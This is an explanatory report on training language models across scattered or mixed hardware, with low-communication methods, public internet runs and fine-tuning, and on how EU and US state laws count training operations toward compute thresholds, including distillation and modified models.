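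Language models also run on microcontrollers, but so far only as demonstrations. In July 2026 a developer ran one with 28.9 million parameters on an ESP32-S3, a chip that costs about $10 (Killian, 2026, *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*). The model uses a technique from Google's Gemma models, in which many of the parameters form a large table with separate entries for each token. The chip looks up only the current token's entries, so the table can stay in slow flash storage. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take about 14.5 MB, just under the board's 16 MB of flash. It has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the 3-billion-parameter model on the OnePlus 12.

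## Training across scattered or mixed devices

Devices that train a model together change the same set of parameters, so they have to keep exchanging their changes. Each one also needs far more memory than it would for inference, where each device works alone with its own copy of the finished model. These two requirements are the main reason companies train large models in data centres full of closely linked chips.

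### Memory, arithmetic and links

Training commonly needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold four 32-bit numbers. These are the parameter itself, its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction it needs, and two running averages of past gradients, which help the software choose the size of each change. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs at least 128 GB to train, compared with 4 GB to run in 4-bit form. An app that can use 2 GB of a phone's memory could train at most about 125 million parameters this way.

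Arithmetic also rules out a single small machine. A device that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s, about a third of the peak speed of NVIDIA's A100, would need about 32 years to perform 10^23 operations. Large numbers help a great deal, at least on paper. A million devices that each sustain 10^13 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 operations in under 12 days if communication were free. (Even 10^13 is more than the Xiaomi 15's NPU reaches at its 16-bit peak, so these would have to be laptops or better.)

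Communication between devices can add a lot of time to training. In ordinary data-parallel training, every device holds the whole model and processes part of a batch of text. The devices then average their gradients before the next step. For 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the gradients take up 16 GB, and sending them over a 10 Mbit/s link takes about 3.6 hours.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model of about this size with batches of 8.4 million tokens. The million devices could do the arithmetic for such a batch in 0.04 seconds, but would then wait more than three hours for the gradients. Most of the devices would have no work, because the batch contains only 2,048 sequences of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over typical home connections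 would take 5,000 years.

### Low-communication training

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that exchanges changes far less often:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text. A site can be a data centre or a single machine.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round, and sends out these differences.
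4. The software averages the differences, applies the result to the shared model, and sends the new version to every site for the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites lower it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases of 0.10 and 0.06 average 0.08, so the shared parameter becomes 0.92. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which pushes each parameter a little further in the direction it moved in earlier rounds. This worked better than plain averaging in the experiments.

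DiLoCo trained a model of 150 million parameters across eight sites and reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sites communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training. However, they started from a partly trained model, and the largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters.

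Later versions also shrink the messages. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had sites exchange one piece of the model at a time, keep training while the data travelled, and round the differences to 4 bits. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit differences take up 4 GB and take 53 minutes to send over the 10 Mbit/s link. But a site sends them only once every few hundred steps and can keep training meanwhile. In simulations with 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s kept the chips busy 95 percent of the time, while ordinary training needed 300 Gbit/s.

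Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, went further and sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so an update averages about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than sending every difference at 32 bits. Each site saves most of what it left out and adds it to the next round. With this compression, an update for the 8-billion-parameter model would take about three minutes to send.

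Training a model across separate sites can lower its quality, and the loss grows with the number of sites. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training at several model sizes. With eight sites, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9 percent higher for a model of 35 million parameters but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. With two sites, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at the larger size.

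Epoch AI calculates from these results that training across eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites, it estimates that reaching the same quality would take six times as many operations. That is a long way to extrapolate from eight sites, and the real figure for a large model could be lower because the penalty shrinks as models grow.

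### Splitting one model over many machines

In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre GPUs. To use smaller machines, developers can split the model by layers into a pipeline. Each machine runs a sequence through its few layers and passes the intermediate results to the machine holding the next few. The corrections then pass back through the machines in reverse order.

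A pipeline sends data between machines for every sequence, so slow links hurt it even more. In 2026 Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven pipeline stages, over the internet. They designed the model so that the intermediate results sent between stages could be 100 times smaller. Every 20 steps, machines that held the same stage averaged 5 percent of their parameters in the background.

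Over 40 days, outside contributors connected 330 machines, more than half of them with RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. Training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. These machines were more powerful than ordinary home computers. Each needed 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory and a 200 Mbit/s connection, and the median contributor had 504 GB of main memory. Pluralis supplied 44 of the roughly 100 machines working at any one time, including all those for the first and last stages.

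### The largest public runs

The table compares Pluralis-8B with four other models trained over the internet. The figures for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B come from Lidin and colleagues, and those for Orion-100B come from Cruz's *Orion-100B*. Avraham and colleagues measured the number of operations used to train Pluralis-8B. The other totals are calculated at six operations per parameter per token.

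| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Training operations | Reported efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Machines of approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 groups, most with 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
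| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 100 GPUs at a time, many of them gaming cards | 3.1 × 10^22 | 63% of an H100 cluster's |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five data centres | 6.6 × 10^20 | 65% of a data centre's speed |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant-72B's 94.5 percent is the share of time its machines spent computing, since they computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. It does not measure any loss of quality. Pluralis-8B's 63 percent means that it processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of rated chip speed as an H100 cluster training a similar model. Orion-100B's 65 percent leaves out the pauses for synchronising, which took 18 percent of the time. With them included, the run was a little over half as fast as a data centre.

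Covenant-72B also needed faster links than its compression might suggest. Each update was about 2 GB, and every participant had to download updates from up to 19 others. Downloading them in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbit/s. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 Mbit/s per node, which is consistent with that figure only if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs.

The quality of the results varies a lot. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on the knowledge test MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what random guessing would get on four-choice questions. Orion-100B was a two-day demonstration. Reaching Charles and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would require two trillion tokens, which would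 take seven years at its speed of about 9,000 tokens per second.

All of these runs used far less compute than frontier models. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, the biggest run in the table, used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Its batch sizes and timings imply a speed of roughly 7 × 10^16 operations per second. At that speed, reaching the threshold would take nearly five years.

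Epoch AI finds that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because it does not expect these projects to gather enough hardware this decade.

One of its comparisons is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have performed 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU figure. Its volunteers' computers ran largely separate simulations, though, so the comparison shows how much hardware people might lend but not how well it could train a single model.

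Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across devices. A model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference, so scattered machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines writing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

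### Different chips in one run

Low-communication training also makes it easier to use different chips at different sites. Chips within one site usually have to match because they exchange data at every step, but sites exchange only parameter changes with each other.

The main difficulty is that fast sites can end up waiting for slow ones. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which a central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups of Google TPUs from two generations. The slowest group was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added random delays.

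When the program waited for every group, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 percent on text tests. When it waited for only one group, no chip sat idle, but the score fell to 51.4. Adding a short wait for more groups to report kept the chips fully busy and raised the score to 55.3.

The same design limits the damage when chips fail. If each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million would lose one about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, training with eight independent groups kept 88 percent of the capacity doing useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips. For a company with large data centres, this tolerance of failures may matter as much as the reduced need for bandwidth.

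Avraham and colleagues mixed several models of GPU, and in smaller experiments found that training tolerated differences of up to tenfold between machines. But all the contributors' GPUs came from NVIDIA, and Google's test used only TPUs. Using chips from two makers for one model, as Amazon did with Nova Pro, adds the differences in software and rounding described earlier.

### Federated learning on phones

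DiLoCo grew out of federated learning, which Google has used since 2017 to improve Gboard, its phone keyboard. A phone downloads the current model while it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. It trains the model briefly on what its owner has typed and sends back only the resulting changes to it. A server averages the changes from many phones and sends out a new version. The main purpose is privacy, since the typed text stays on the phone.

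The models are tiny by current standards. In 2018 Google described a next-word predictor with 1.4 million parameters, which it trained on 1.5 million phones in four to five days. At 16 bits per parameter, an update for that model is 2.8 MB and takes about two seconds to send over a 10 Mbit/s link. An 8-billion-parameter model is nearly 6,000 times larger.

### Fine-tuning on one graphics card

Adapting a finished model is already practical on a single gaming card. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. A typical grid of parameters in a language model measures 4,096 by 4,096 and holds 16.8 million parameters. LoRA adds two thin grids, one 4,096 by 16 and one 16 by 4,096, whose product is a correction of the same shape as the original. Together, the thin grids hold 131,072 parameters, less than 1 percent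 as many as the original grid.

Only the new parameters need gradients and running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 40 million of them, which take up 0.64 GB at 16 bytes each. The fixed model adds 4 GB in 4-bit form. With short training texts, the whole job usually fits on a card with 12 or 16 GB. The 2023 paper "QLoRA", which describes a method that combines LoRA with 4-bit storage, reported fine-tuning a 33-billion-parameter model on one 24 GB consumer card in less than 12 hours.

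Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B also takes little compute. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens come to 5 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them takes 2.4 × 10^17 operations, or 40 minutes at 10^14 FLOP/s. Meta's original training of the model on 15 trillion tokens took about three million times as much compute. Fine-tuning needs so much less because it builds on that training. The EU has separate guidance on when fine-tuning a model makes someone the provider of a new one.

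### Rules that assume one large site

The cluster-reporting rule in US Executive Order 14110 covered only clusters within a single data centre, while California's proposed SB 1047 used the same speed figures without that condition (Harned, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*). One site's capacity is no longer a reliable guide to the size of a training run, because a run can be split across sites. Google, for example, has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

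Counting training operations avoids this problem, because the total does not depend on where the machines are. But someone has to add up the operations from every machine, and a cloud company can confirm only the work done on its own. In the public runs, the organiser was in a better position to calculate the total. Pluralis's servers admitted every machine and tracked how much text the run had processed, and the company published the total number of operations.

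Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on large data centres, training over the internet limits which models regulators can reach. So far that limit is well below the EU threshold. Training runs spread across several large sites owned by one company are likely to pass the threshold much sooner. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft, Google and others are already building linked data centres that could be used this way. Each site would still be large and easy to find, and the company would have the plan for the whole run, but a regulator would need to add up the compute used at all the sites.

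## Counting training operations across different chips and number formats

A company that trains one model at several sites, or on several kinds of chip, has to add up all the operations to compare the total with a legal threshold. The total depends on which calculations count as operations, how the company estimates their number, and how much of the work behind the model counts as training. The EU, California and New York have settled only some of these points.

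### The wording of the thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its training used a cumulative total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers typically store such a number as an integer of fixed precision scaled by a power of a fixed base. In base 10, for example, 0.00325 is 325 scaled by 10^−5. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, changed the definition of a safety component and added definitions for smaller companies, but did not change how the Act defines a floating-point operation.

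The Act places lighter duties on all general-purpose models but sets no numerical threshold for identifying them. Under the indicative criterion in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

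California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Executive Order 14110 used the same words, as quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act also uses this wording, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final version follows California's law closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it also gives the state's Department of Financial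 Services broad power to make rules. The department may therefore be able to specify how developers should count training operations.

| Rule | Threshold | Unit in the text | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Floating-point operations | In force |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose model | 10^23 | FLOP | In use, not binding |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | In force |
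| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | Revoked in 2025 |

Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.07 × 10^25 operations, is just over the EU's threshold but only about a tenth of the way to California's.

No federal law has replaced the executive order's threshold, and the state thresholds may not last. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Two drafts in Congress would override state laws. The House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate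 draft would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). After the November midterm elections, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) called a federal standard possible but predicted that the patchwork of state laws would continue.

### Whether integers and analogue signals count

The California and New York laws clearly cover integer arithmetic. On a plain reading, the EU's definition does not, because multiplying two 8-bit integers involves no floating-point numbers.

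This difference has mattered little so far because developers train nearly all large models in floating point. Gradients vary greatly in size, and rounding a group of them to 8-bit integers with a shared scale turns any gradient a thousand times smaller than the largest into zero. Floating-point formats keep small values by giving each number its own exponent.

Some newer formats are hard to classify as integer or floating-point. In one, a block of 32 small integers are all scaled by the same power of two. Each value is an integer scaled by an exponent of a fixed base, which is how the Act describes a floating-point number, even though the chip multiplies integers.

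| Arithmetic | EU AI Act | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floating-point, 4 to 32 bits | Covered | Covered |
| Integers that share a power-of-two scale | Arguably covered | Covered |
| Ordinary integers | Not covered on a plain reading | Covered |
| Spikes that trigger integer additions | Not covered on a plain reading | Covered |
| Analogue currents or light | Only as an equivalent number of operations | Only as an equivalent number of operations |

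Analogue chips fit neither law's wording well. They can add by merging currents in a wire, and those currents are neither integers nor floating-point numbers, although a converter later turns the result into a digital number. A regulator could argue that both laws use operations as a unit of measurement, because the EU's threshold is for an amount of computation "measured in" floating-point operations and California's is for a quantity of computing power. On that reading, a developer would have to report how many digital operations the same training would have taken, and integer operations would also count towards the EU threshold.

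The Commission's guidelines support this reading to some extent, because they let developers calculate the total from the size of the model and its training data. That method gives the same answer whether the chip multiplies with floating-point numbers, integers or electrical currents. Relying on the narrow reading would also be risky for a developer, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even below the threshold.

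The words "or assignment" cause a different problem, because assigning a value means storing it, and a chip stores a new running total after every multiply-accumulate. If each store counted as an operation, a multiply-accumulate would be three operations instead of two, and a training run of 7 × 10^24 operations would become 1.05 × 10^25. The Commission's formula ignores assignments, so developers can probably do the same.

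### The Commission's two methods

Written as a formula, the hardware-based method is:

$$C=N\cdot L\cdot H\cdot U$$

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. The Commission's example is an image-generating model with a billion parameters, which took 200,000 hours on A100 GPUs. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 percent:

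$$200{,}000\times3{,}600\times(3\times10^{14})\times0.5\approx1.1\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The Commission rounds this to 10^23, the level of its criterion for general-purpose models. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 40 percent, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22, below that level.

Developers also have to enter utilisation in the formula as the share of its peak arithmetic that a chip performs. Erben and colleagues put this at 20 to 60 percent for most language-model training. NVIDIA's standard monitoring software instead reports the share of time in which a GPU is doing anything at all, which can be close to 100 percent while the chip performs 40 percent of its peak arithmetic.

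The other method, which the Commission calls architecture-based, uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

$$C\approx6\cdot P\cdot D$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, training a model with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model is therefore above the 10^23 FLOP line.

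The Commission offers this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. With Qwen3.6 35B A3B, counting all 35 billion parameters instead of the 3 billion active ones would inflate the total almost twelvefold.

The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gave 4.06 × 10^25 operations, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula.

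The Commission's test for when this extra work is negligible appears to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Any model with a billion parameters would pass with a context of a million tokens, so the test excludes almost nothing. The scaling-law paper that the Commission cites uses the model's width instead of its parameter count. Width is the length of the list of numbers the model holds for each token. A model with a width of 4,096 would pass that version of the test only if its context were well below 49,000 tokens.

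### Margins and disagreements

A provider may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. A report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore acceptable even if the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission expects providers to record their assumptions and, if the first estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring their use of compute. Providers that notify the Commission must give their estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25.

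Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so for some models the gap was probably twofold or more.

The average gap is about as large as the Commission's margin. If the estimates are 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations, the gap is 29 percent of the higher estimate and 40 percent of the lower. A provider that reports the higher figure is within the margin even if the lower is correct, but one that reports the lower figure may be outside it.

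Part of the gap may come from repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission excludes these repeats, so a developer who measures the operations the chips performed has to subtract them.

Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. In the average case, the result would be within a factor of about 1.18 of each estimate. An annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just over the EU threshold and the harmonic mean is just under it. The Commission does not require both estimates, so a provider close to the threshold can choose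 the method that gives the lower number, as long as it believes the result.

SB 53 sets no method for estimating training operations and no margin of error. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model meets them.

### Fleets of mixed chips

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 6,000 newer chips and 4,000 older ones:

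| Chips | Number | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer | 6,000 | 10^15 | 40% | 1.87 × 10^25 |
| Older | 4,000 | 4 × 10^14 | 20% | 0.25 × 10^25 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The Commission's formula has room for only one peak speed and one utilisation. For a mixed fleet, the guidelines call for the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type, which here is 7.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. They also call for the average utilisation, without explaining how to weight it. If the developer weights it by the number of chips too, it is 32 percent, and the formula gives:

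$$10{,}000\times7{,}776{,}000\times(7.6\times10^{14})\times0.32\approx1.9\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This total is 11 percent too low. The older chips make up 40 percent of the fleet but only 21 percent of its peak capacity, so their low utilisation pulls the average down too far. Weighting utilisation by capacity gives an average of 35.8 percent and the correct total. If the older chips had the higher utilisation, the simple averages would overstate the total.

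An error of 11 percent is well within the Commission's margin, but it can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. If the same fleet had run for 45 days, the correct total would be 1.06 × 10^25 operations, while simple averages would give 9.5 × 10^24.

It is safer to calculate the operations for each type of chip separately and add the results. The Commission already lets developers split the calculation by time when the number of chips changes during training, applying the formula to each period and adding the totals.

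### Number formats

Halving the number of bits in each number typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. In the example above, the 6,000 newer chips perform 1.87 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If that total is based on their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, and their peak speed for 8-bit numbers is twice as high, they would perform 3.7 × 10^25 8-bit operations in the same time at the same utilisation. The difference is larger on some chips, such as NVIDIA's Rubin, which is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

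The Commission counts all these operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The US export-control score for chips weights operations by bit length, so a format that is twice as fast because it has half the bits doesn't raise a chip's score.

Erben and colleagues give a reason to count training operations equally across number formats. A model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. A developer who switches to a smaller format usually gets more useful training from the same chips, and the count rises accordingly. This is less certain for 4-bit training, where each operation may contribute less.

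The format still matters in the hardware-based method, even though operations count equally in every format, because the developer must use the chips' peak speed for the format used in the run. Using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would give half the true total, or less than a quarter on Rubin. When jobs in different formats share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

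### The BitNet coefficient

Erben and colleagues also suggest that very low precision could reduce the number of operations counted. In BitNet, a design for language models, almost every weight is either −1 or +1, so the chip can add or subtract each input instead of multiplying it. The researchers estimate that this could cut the coefficient in the training formula from 6 to 0.16. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would then count as only 2.7 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold.

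However, the 0.16 comes from energy use. Erben and colleagues use figures for a model with 30 billion parameters, in which multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers takes 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the BitNet equivalents take 0.20. They divide 6 by the ratio of these figures, 38.3, to get 0.16. This calculation shows that the operations use less energy, but not that there are fewer of them.

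The figure of 0.16 per parameter per token cannot be an operation count for a dense model, because more than five in six parameters would then take part in no operation. Even running a trained BitNet model takes at least one addition or subtraction for every parameter.

In training, the forward pass needs one addition per parameter per token. Passing the errors back through the model needs another, since this step uses the same −1 and +1 weights. Calculating the change to each weight still takes a multiplication and an addition, because it combines inputs with errors, and neither is limited to −1 and +1. That makes about four operations per parameter per token, and a count of 10^26 operations would become 6.7 × 10^25.

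On current GPUs, the saving would probably disappear. BitNet keeps a high-precision copy of every weight during training, because each update is too small to turn a −1 into a +1. The software updates this copy and rounds it again for each forward pass. GPUs usually process the rounded weights with their ordinary matrix-multiplication circuits, which takes the full six operations.

Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations a chip actually performs, and an annex to their study advises counting operations at every precision equally. Both recommendations conflict with the 0.16 figure. The Commission's final guidelines do not allow a discount based on energy. If a chip did carry out BitNet's additions as integer operations, the EU's wording might exclude them, but California's would include them.

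### What belongs in the total

The Commission counts different work for its two thresholds. For the 10^23 criterion, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Work | Counts towards 10^25? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
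| Generating private synthetic data | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and tests for dangerous behaviour | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the provider discards | No |
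| Inference after release | No |

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. If a provider has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to write all 100 is counted. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Erben and colleagues would also have exempted private synthetic data that other developers could reuse, but they acknowledge that an introductory passage of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

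Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Using the training formula alone would leave out more than 99 percent of these operations. Erben and colleagues count the self-play because the games depended on the model's current state and would have been much less useful for training another model.

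Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same issue on a smaller scale. In INTELLECT-2's training, four-fifths of the compute went into writing attempts at problems, and a count based only on model updates would miss it. SB 53 explicitly includes "reinforcement learning" but has no general rule on synthetic data.

Inference after release counts under neither law, although it can partly substitute for training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can often make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 and still stay below the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference into account. But a developer can't know before release how long users will let a model reason, and the same model may give one customer a short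 answer and work for hours for another.

### Distillation

Leaving the teacher's training out of the compute count can change a model's legal status. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The teacher generates 100 billion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 10^22 operations. The developer then trains a student with 8 billion parameters on this data and 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

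Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want regulators to count everything a developer spent on the way to the final system, including the training of teachers. They call the omission of this work the "distillation loophole". Pistillo and Villalobos propose a compromise, in which regulators would allow for a saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses an earlier model. The three approaches give these totals for the student:

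| Approach | Student's total | Over 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission guidelines | 7.4 × 10^23 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, with the full tenfold adjustment | 7.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the outputs of DeepSeek's more powerful R1 model. Its widely quoted $6 million training budget left out the cost of training R1. They praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting the training of such teacher models, but the final version excludes it. Similarly, New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

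The exclusion has practical reasons. A developer who buys answers from another company's model usually does not know how much compute was used to train it. One teacher can also have dozens of students, and counting its full training compute for each of them would put many weak models over the threshold. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to measure how much a teacher's training contributes to a student's abilities. Text on the public web also contains the output of many AI models, so a developer may be training on output from teachers it cannot identify.

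Casper and colleagues answer some of these objections. They would accept reasonable estimates for outside models and exempt openly available resources. To prevent abuse, regulators could still count resources that the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months. They also want a separate threshold for development costs. But they do not solve the problem of one teacher model with many students. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored far below R1 in mathematics, yet their rule would count all of R1's training compute toward the student's total.

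The case for counting the teacher's training operations is strongest when the developer trained the teacher itself, since it then knows how many there were. But the exclusion matters less if the teacher is also on the EU market, because the developer then has to meet the systemic-risk duties for the teacher too. The gap is larger when the developer never releases a powerful teacher. The Commission treats a model used only internally as being on the market if that use is essential to something the developer supplies to others. Training a commercial student might qualify, but the guidelines do not mention this case.

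### Modified models

If the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. If another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Few companies come close to this threshold. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so a modifier would need to use more than 2.4 × 10^23. The single-GPU fine-tuning job described in the previous section used a millionth of that. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

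If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The ordinary limit for an original that took 6 × 10^25 operations would be 2 × 10^25, so a modifier who can estimate the original's compute may be able to use six times as much before becoming a provider.

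Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a much lower limit. They found that once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 percent of the original training compute, it produces a statistically significant improvement of about 2 percent in a model's general performance. They therefore recommended that the United States count fine-tuning above 15 percent towards the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

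The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the EU's threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25. Neither company has to notify the Commission under these criteria, because the first is below the threshold and the second has added only 28 percent. If the first company had done all the work itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. Even without a notification, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk.

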